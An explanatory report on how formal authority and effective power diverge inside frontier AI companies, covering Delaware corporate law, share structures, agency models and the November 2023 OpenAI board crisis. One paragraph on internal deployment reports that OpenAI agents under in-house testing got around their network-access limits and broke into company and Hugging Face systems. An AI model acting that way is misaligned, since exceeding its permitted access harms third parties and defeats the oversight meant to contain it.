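# Formal Authority and Effective Power Inside Frontier AI Companies

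## Which decisions matter in an AI company, and who is supposed to make them?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within a week. In May 2025 an employee of xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, changed the instructions that steer its chatbot Grok without authorization.

OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Such companies have a board of directors, executives, committees and written procedures that set out who may decide what. Nobody could have predicted either episode from those procedures alone.

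Formal authority is the right to decide, granted by law, a company's charter, a contract or company policy. Effective power is the ability to determine what happens, with or without that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates "the right to decide" from "the effective control over decisions", which it calls real authority, and credits the sociologist Max Weber with noticing that officials can run a bureaucracy they do not own. In the paper's example, shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Usually the same person has both the right and the power, and the difference never comes up. OpenAI's board had the authority to remove Altman but not the power to keep him out. The xAI employee had the power to make a change without the authority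 to do so, though the company later reversed it.

A veto is the power to stop a decision, and many people in an AI company can only advise against one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines who inside each laboratory can stop the training or deployment of a system. It excludes anyone who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns.

### How a model is made and served, and what there is to decide

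The decisions that matter are how to allocate computing power, whether to start a training run, whether to use a model inside the company, whether to release it, how to change its behavior, and whether to withdraw it. What each involves depends on how developers make and run their models.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at each step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A frontier pretraining run occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Starting one is therefore largely a decision about how to allocate chips, because chips used for one run are unavailable for other work, including safety research.

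Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Commitments of that size give the company a strong reason to keep its chips busy, so whoever signs the contracts has already partly decided that there will be another training run.

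Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, staff train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can grade. This stage determines much of what the model will help with or refuse, and how it behaves as an agent, taking actions through software tools over many steps. Developers can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, so one expensive pretraining run may be the basis for several products.

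Staff can use a model well before any customer can. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, needs no public announcement, so it is easy to overlook as a decision. It can affect other companies even when no release decision is involved, as in an incident that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. From May to July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing in-house got around the limits on their network access and broke into some of the company's own systems and some at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

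When OpenAI and Anthropic release their leading models, they keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A developer that serves the model itself can withdraw it later, though this cuts off customers who have built products on it. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, so any veto has to come before publication.

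Even where withdrawal is possible, the right to approve a release may matter less than it seems. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want companies to keep records of the earlier ones, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, and which incidents to class as minor. An executive with an undisputed right to approve a launch may be relying on a summary of tests that other people chose, after the company has already paid for the model.

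Some ways of changing a released model's behavior are much faster than others. More post-training changes the weights and takes a team. Editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before every conversation, takes minutes and leaves the weights alone. Developers can also adjust filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them, without retraining the model. Edits to prompts and filters require only production access, the technical ability to change the system that users are being served. The employee at xAI changed a system prompt. One person with production access can alter what millions of users read, although no engineer could start a frontier pretraining run alone and unnoticed.

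### The chain from shareholders to staff

Ordinary company law determines who holds power over a business in general and allows them to delegate it, but it has no rules specific to training runs or releases. Delaware law matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations.

Shareholders, whom American law calls stockholders, elect the directors, normally for one-year terms, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Roven v. Cotter*. The board alone has the authority to manage the business, according to the law casebook on Open Casebook, despite the popular idea that shareholders own and run it. The rule is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, under which the board manages the business or others manage it "under the direction of" the board. A board of seven people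 who meet a few times a year will not manage much directly, so nearly all the arrangements described below depend on that quoted phrase.

The board appoints the officers, including the chief executive, unless the company's bylaws set out another way of choosing them. Officers hire staff and delegate to them. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board itself makes business decisions such as setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, and directors must rely on subordinates for the rest. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on what officers and employees report. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read such reports critically, but courts generally step in only over gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and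 in good faith, even if it turned out badly. So a board that approves a release based on management's test results will usually have met its legal obligations.

Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any or all directors without giving a reason. The main exception is a board whose directors serve staggered terms, where shareholders normally need cause. The power to remove directors doesn't give shareholders the right to order a particular model held back.

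### Where AI companies depart from the ordinary pattern

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares, describes its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long run.

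Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors more freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, a conventional company whose directors in 2022 could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they thought him the wrong owner. The Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that public benefit corporations are treated differently in July 2026, in a case that the law firm Cooley (2026) summarizes. Shareholders of MPower Financing, which lends to international students, sued over a rescue financing that allowed two funds to raise their stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent. In a conventional company, the court would have asked whether the directors had tried to get the best price reasonably available. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation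 do not face that test, because they must balance other interests against price, and it dismissed the suit.

The people the mission is meant to serve get no matching right. Directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the directors' balancing, and they need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, $2 million worth is about 22,500 shares. A fund could easily hold that many, but it would then have to show that the directors' decision was uninformed, conflicted or so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Public benefit status therefore gives directors a defense if they put the mission ahead of profit, but puts only light pressure on them to do so.

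Another device is a nonprofit parent, which has no shareholders who could vote out its directors. If the nonprofit controls a company, that company's investors cannot remove the company's directors either. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on profits. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

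Companies can also separate votes from money by issuing classes of shares with different rights, usually so that founders can sell shares and keep control. According to figures cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Delaware law also allows a charter to give one class the right to elect particular directors, in which case only that class can remove them without cause.

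Anthropic's share classes carry different voting rights and claims on profits. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no general vote; Zinner gives their combined stake as about 28 percent. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills the other four through a single Class T share, though Ortutay notes that the board's nominating committee must also consent to one of the four.

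Under section 141(c), a board can give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of its powers, except those over bylaw changes and a few matters that need a shareholder vote. A staff committee has only the powers that an executive has delegated to it and can take back. OpenAI uses both kinds of committee for model releases. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

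Anthropic's listing documents are less clear on this point. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The board could make that decision, since officers act under its direction, but on Frazier's reading the prospectus does not require executives to bring it to the board.

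### Who normally holds which right

The table shows the usual arrangement, which a company's charter or safety framework may change. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must happen when a model has them. The upper rows and the last row follow from company law. The middle rows depend on internal policies that differ between companies and that outsiders seldom see in full.

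| Actor | Formal right it normally has | Where the right comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board of directors | Direct the business, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, overrule any officer | Corporation law and the charter |
| Chief executive | Decide whatever the board has not kept for itself, usually including computing budgets and releases | Bylaws and board resolutions |
| Research leads | Propose training runs and direct research within the computing budget they receive | Delegation from the chief executive |
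| Safety staff | Test models, report results, recommend safeguards or delay; a veto only if a policy grants one | Safety framework and company policy |
| Engineers | Change systems within their assigned permissions, after whatever review the company requires | Company policy |
| Employees as a group | No vote on company decisions; each may resign | Employment contracts |
| Investors | If their shares carry votes, elect and remove directors and vote on mergers and charter changes; enforce their contracts | Corporation law, share terms and contracts |

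Anthropic's employees are an exception. The company has created a Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries no claim on profits but gives them a vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

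## Why can someone without the right to decide end up deciding?

A charter or policy can give someone the right to decide, but the people under them still have to go along with the decision. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) contrasts employment with a sale, where the buyer pays for something both sides have specified. A worker instead agrees to let the boss choose later from a range of tasks, which Simon called the worker's area of acceptance. The boss has authority only within that range.

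Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. In an AI company, that basis can be knowing more than whoever has the right to decide, or controlling something the company cannot do without.

### Approving what you cannot check

Aghion and Tirole use a model of two people to work out how knowledge affects who ends up deciding. The principal has the right to decide, and the agent looks for projects and proposes one. They could be a board and its management, or a chief executive and a division manager. Economists call it an agency problem when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different.

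There are at least three possible projects, but only one can go ahead, and they look alike until someone investigates. At least one is so bad for each party that neither would choose without investigating. The principal's favorite earns her a profit of B. The agent's favorite gives him a private benefit of b, such as better career prospects. If his favorite goes ahead, she gets αB on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets βb on average. α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and they measure how closely the two parties' interests match.

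The principal and the agent each choose how hard to investigate. The principal learns the payoffs from every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e. Investigating reduces their own payoffs by g_P(E) and g_A(e) respectively, amounts that rise faster as the probabilities increase. The agent's wage is fixed, so the analysis can leave it out.

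If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her favorite whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because it is worth αB to her on average and a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. If neither learns anything, nothing goes ahead. Adding up these cases gives the expected payoffs of the principal and the agent:

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

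u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

To find the principal's best effort, hold e fixed and ask what a little more E brings. She gains B in the extra cases where she now knows the answer, but in a fraction e of them she would have had αB anyway, by approving the agent's proposal. She should keep investigating until the net gain equals her marginal cost, g_P′(E). The agent's effort pays off only when the principal knows nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. So the best choices satisfy

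(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The principal investigates less when the agent is diligent and wants mostly the same things she does. The agent investigates less when the principal is likely to overrule him.

As a worked example, suppose B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.6, with costs of c_P·E²/2 for the principal and c_A·e²/2 for the agent, and c_A = 1.25. If c_P is also 1.25, the two conditions become 1 − 0.6e = 1.25E and 1 − E = 1.25e, which gives E = 0.675 and e = 0.260. If the principal is overloaded, so that finding anything out is eight times as costly for her and c_P = 10, E falls to 0.055 and e rises to 0.756.

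| What happens | Principal with time (c_P = 1.25) | Overloaded principal (c_P = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She knows the payoffs and chooses | 67.5% | 5.5% |
| She does not know, and approves his proposal | 8.4% | 71.5% |
| Neither knows, and nothing goes ahead | 24.0% | 23.0% |

Her formal rights are the same in both columns. Her expected profit falls by a third, from 0.73 to 0.48, but she may not mind. After subtracting the cost of her own effort, her payoff rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47, because she puts almost no effort into checking and the agent works nearly three times as hard. Aghion and Tirole say the effect can go either way, so with other numbers she could be worse off. Still, an overloaded board could be comfortable with an arrangement that produces worse decisions.

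Suppose instead that the principal has time (c_P = 1.25) but gives the agent the right to decide. He picks his favorite whenever he knows the payoffs, and the conditions become (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e). He then gets his way in 67.5 percent of cases, less than the 71.5 percent he gets when an overloaded principal keeps every right.

Whether the agent shares information with the principal depends on the same quantities. Suppose he could tell her something that made her investigation a little easier. He gets βb on average if she learns the payoffs, and b with probability e if she doesn't, so he gains from telling her only when β is larger than e. Under the principal with time, e is 0.26 and β is 0.6, so he tells her. Under the overloaded principal, e is 0.76, so he would rather keep quiet.

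### Directors as overloaded principals

The board of an AI company is usually closer to the right-hand column. Outside directors tend to have other jobs, and the law lets them rely on officers' reports, so leaving E low carries little legal risk. One meeting might have to cover a financing round, a data-center contract, a lawsuit and a model release with a long technical report. Aghion and Tirole show that an owner who wants initiative from her staff will deliberately take on some overload, since she has no other credible way to promise to leave them alone. This may work well for a product business, but it is a poor way to learn about risks that management would rather not raise.

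Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, and every month of delay is a month of lost sales. Suppose that α is still 0.6, that investigations take two months on average and could finish at any time, and that interest is negligible. Another month of investigating costs her 0.6 of a month's full profit, but gives her a one-in-two chance of raising profit in every remaining month by 0.4 of that amount. She should therefore stop investigating when three months of the product's life remain. She would delay a model with a nine-month life for up to six months, but approve one with a three-month life without investigating. An AI developer that expects competitors to overtake its model within a few months is close to the three-month case. Management can also create urgency by bringing a proposal late, although Aghion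 and Tirole note that a suspicious principal may then investigate harder.

If the board can step in only after work has begun, it also has to weigh what the company would lose by reversing course, and will overrule management only when the gain is larger than that loss. Once a company has paid for a training run and promised the model to customers, a director needs a much stronger objection than she would have needed at the planning stage.

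All of this assumes that an unexamined proposal is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. A director who thinks an unexamined release could do more harm than good has reason to refuse it. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the plausible projects would hurt the principal. She can use her formal authority to make the agent disclose what he knows, by approving nothing until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A rule against releasing a model until staff have shown that it lacks some dangerous capability works in the same way, but it gives the board much less power if directors cannot verify the test results and have to take them on trust.

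Having several superiors can weaken oversight too. Suppose seven directors replace the principal who has time. Each finds investigating as hard as she did and receives a seventh of the profit, and whatever one learns, they all know. Each does very little, because the others may find out anyway and most of the benefit goes to them. The chance of knowing the answer falls from 67.5 percent for the single principal to about 33 percent for the board, and the share of cases in which the agent's proposal is approved without that knowledge rises from 8.4 to 36 percent. This result depends on how much effort it takes to learn a given amount. If each director can learn a modest amount with almost no effort, a larger board will know more.

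Directors may also want different things. Anthropic's might, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of them and the others are elected in the general vote. Disagreement gives each group a reason to check for itself, and a veto is more likely if each group has one. Where the board works by consensus, management may be able to play one group against the other.

A superior may also knowingly let through a proposal that is not the best one for her, because overruling it would discourage her subordinate from making another. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she has the information and chooses not to act on it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that all delegation inside a company is this kind of restraint, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. From outside, a board that knowingly let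 the chief executive launch ten models looks the same as one that understood none of them, because the minutes would record ten approvals either way. The difference shows only when the board objects to something it cares about, and by then a chief executive used to getting his way may treat the objection as a breach of their tacit agreement.

Pay also affects who ends up deciding. When an agent's pay depends on results the principal can measure, she has less reason to check his proposals and he has more reason to make them. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters gave the mature businesses budgets and bonuses and otherwise left them alone, but was closely involved in high-technology businesses, whose results were harder to measure. An AI company's revenue is easy to measure but the risks of its models are not, so a board that relies on stock awards instead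 of supervision is treating the company like one of GE's mature businesses.

### What a company cannot replace

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a principal who knows what she wants always gets it. The agent cannot quit, and he has no reason to, because her decisions never leave him worse off on average than having no project at all. They note that the model would have to include quitting if her favorite project could leave him much worse off. OpenAI's directors made up their minds and fired Altman in November 2023, so rubber-stamping cannot explain why he was back within a week.

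An agent who threatens to leave can get his way even when the principal knows all the payoffs. Suppose her favorite project is worth 1 to her and the agent's is worth 0.6 to her. If he would leave rather than carry out her project, and it is worth only 0.5 to her without him, she does better to give way. The threat works only if the agent's outside option, meaning what he could do instead of staying, is better for him than going along with her, and if his leaving would be worse for her than conceding.

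Economists have mostly looked for this kind of power in property. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then finds that it could sell more. If the contract does not mention a further print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. They call this a residual right of control and define ownership as holding all the rights over an asset that a contract has not given away. A developer that rents its computing power is in the publisher's position when it needs more chips than the contract provides.

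*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the right to keep other people away from an asset, and shows how this gives the owner power over people, who put their effort into serving whoever controls what they need for their work. In one example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich passenger. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the passenger to agree. A three-way split would leave him 80, less than the cost of learning, so he doesn't bother. If the passenger owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef and the passenger split the 240 between them. The chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

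A frontier developer owns or rents the chips its researchers need, but the researchers have to satisfy whoever allocates them, usually a research lead or the chief executive. On Hart and Moore's reasoning, researchers will develop their skills and loyalties with that person in mind and hardly consider the directors.

Ownership explains less about who controls a company when its most valuable resource is its people. Rajan and Zingales give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*. When investors tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay, he left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors kept their legal rights over the agency but lost much of what had made it valuable. Rajan and Zingales argue that colleagues and clients had specialized in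 working with Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him, so his talent gave him control over theirs. Economists call a manager who is this costly to remove entrenched.

Rajan and Zingales had set out the general theory earlier, in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998). A company can give people power by giving them access to its critical resources, without giving them ownership. Access can be the better incentive, because someone who has access to a machine but doesn't own it gains power only by becoming good at working with it, while an owner benefits regardless. The drawback for a company's owners is that they cannot sell or reassign a relationship as they could sell a machine. Rajan and Zingales think that Saatchi's directors should have taken an interest much sooner in who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. At an AI company, the equivalent would be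 a board that has a say in who allocates computing power and who deals with the largest investors.

A company can own and lock up its model weights like any traditional asset, but the knowledge of how to train the next model is mostly in people's heads, and a departing team takes it along. Rajan and Zingales argue that as finance became easier to get, such teams needed their employer less, because they could raise money to buy their own equipment. This is only partly true of frontier AI, where a team also needs many thousands of chips, so its best outside option may be a competitor that already has them. Employers can make leaving more expensive by granting shares that vest over several years, but those shares also give employees a financial interest in who runs the company.

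### Leaving and complaining

People who object to a decision can also stay and argue. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1980) returned to exit (leaving) and voice (trying to change things from inside), two responses he had described in a 1970 book. The book said that exit was normally easy and that voice took time and effort, but he came to think he had overstated both points. Exit means a significant loss for anyone who has invested in a particular relationship, such as a manufacturer that has trained a specialized supplier. Voice can be rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. Customers switch brands if a company's food tastes bad, but they complain if it is a health hazard.

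By this reasoning, employees who believe a model is dangerous will usually argue before they resign. Hirschman gives another reason to expect this: voice, his term for complaint, conveys far more information than a silent departure. Voice is especially useful when nobody, including the producer, is sure what a good product would look like, which is largely true of AI safety. A safety researcher who resigns takes away the detailed objections the board most needed to hear. But a complaint from someone who is easy to replace and controls nothing the company needs is only advice. Management has much more reason to listen if it believes the person might leave and others would follow.

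In any dispute over who decides in an AI company, it therefore helps to ask who had the information and who could leave or withhold something. On the first question, Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom the decisions tend to suit, whose favor people in the organization seek, and how often superiors overrule proposals, allowing for proposals that people never made because they expected a refusal. The answer to the second depends on where such people could go, what the company would lose without them, and whether they would act together. A company can usually absorb one resignation easily, but perhaps not several hundred on the same day.

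## What happened when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in November 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Three days later, about 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. Within two more days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who dismissed him had agreed to leave.

Much of what outsiders know about that week comes from testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. Musk sued the company and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. Nearly everyone involved in Altman's dismissal testified before or during the trial in spring 2026.

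### Who could dismiss him

The highest authority at OpenAI was the board of a nonprofit. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, describes the companies beneath it. The nonprofit controlled a holding company, which it owned jointly with employees and venture investors. The holding company owned most of the capped-profit company, whose earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Any profit above the caps went to the nonprofit.

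Microsoft owned a minority stake in OpenAI's capped-profit company and, like every other investor, had no seat on the nonprofit's board. It had reportedly paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had committed, and OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centers.

The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research center; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the outside directors now had four of the six votes, enough for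 a majority, while the nine-member board would have required five.

In sworn testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until it seemed feasible, when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The directors' chance to act might not have lasted, because they were trying to fill the empty seats. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Toner's testimony that Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert and mostly proposed people with a commercial background. Two more directors loyal to Altman would have raised the number of votes needed for a majority to five.

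Both sides had also considered removing directors. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo step down, because Quora sold a product built on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the board had already agreed to object only to companies that trained their own competing models, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. In October Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her.

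### What the directors say they did not know

Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman had no interest in helping it oversee the company. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner and McCauley confirm that Altman had not told the board about the release.

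Three other complaints concerned a joint safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review models before release. In the testimony Heath quotes, a lawyer read McCauley a list of incidents and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman:

- Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Neither the question nor McCauley's answer identified which of the three it had really approved, so her testimony shows that she felt misled but not how far the claim was from the truth.
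- He had not told them that an early test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft ran, had gone ahead without the joint safety board's review.
- He had said that OpenAI's legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, unnecessary. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots to that effect.

The third complaint has the best support. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever had made the same accusation in writing, but he admitted that he had heard it from Murati. He had never asked the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review.

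McCauley's list also included Altman's resistance to adding a safety expert to the board, his silence about ChatGPT's release, and a false report that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave. Toner also complained that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in the company. The directors discovered this after other investors asked D'Angelo about the fund at a dinner.

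Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund, and that he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem (Lopatto and Field, 2026). In response to the wider charge, he said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

The directors could make all of their safety complaints without believing that a particular model was dangerous. Directors who cannot verify test results themselves lose their only check if the chief executive misreports what the reviewers approved. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, similarly said that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer was assuming that the facts were as Musk's side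 alleged.

### How the directors built their case

After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors about Altman, one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should be fired. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

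He sent the memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also told Sutskever that Altman had been pushed out of the startup investor Y Combinator for similar behavior and that Brockman had essentially been fired from the payments company Stripe. Sutskever did not verify either claim. The memo suggested colleagues the directors might want to question, but he didn't know whether anyone had questioned them. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several people the memo named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He still believed what Murati had told him, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

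The strongest point on Altman's side is that four directors dismissed him on the basis of a long document that relied largely on one executive's evidence, and nobody asked him for his version. The directors investigated in secret because they believed he would use any warning to stop them. But they also did not interview the people whose support they would need a few days later.

### November 17 to 22

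The board voted on Thursday, November 16, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. In his account, they said he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He told them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. The public statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, said his lack of candor was "hindering" the board's work but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit as president within hours. Three senior researchers followed him.

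Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not know the dismissal was coming. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he testified that a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

On Saturday, November 18, Microsoft and other investors pushed for Altman's return, and a senior executive told staff the company was optimistic he would come back. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board reportedly agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but the deadline for the talks passed without a deal.

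That day or the next, the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all as he recalled. He said the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

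At one meeting in those days, OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, or said something even more direct. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, benefits humanity. A director could reasonably believe that an unsafe OpenAI was worse for humanity than no OpenAI, and the nonprofit structure existed so that the board could act on that kind of belief. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that these were not among them.

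On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. By then Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, was working to bring them back. At one point during his absence, Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). Two technology executives reportedly turned down the chief executive's job before the board gave it to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team.

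On Monday, November 20, employees published a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Reports of the number of signers differ, probably because people kept adding their names. Fortune (2023) gave 700, another count from the time gave 745 of 770 employees, and Field, reporting on documents from the trial, gives more than 750.

Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. Heath quotes his explanation under oath: "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

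That evening Nadella said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, quotes his remark that "Surprises are bad".

**Tuesday and Wednesday, November 21 and 22.** The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair alongside the economist Larry Summers. Shear, who had been in charge for about two days, called the outcome the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

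*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff soon afterwards. In his, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

### What the review and the trial decided

The new board gave the investigation to the law firm WilmerHale, overseen by a committee of Taylor and Summers. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024, when Altman also regained his board seat.

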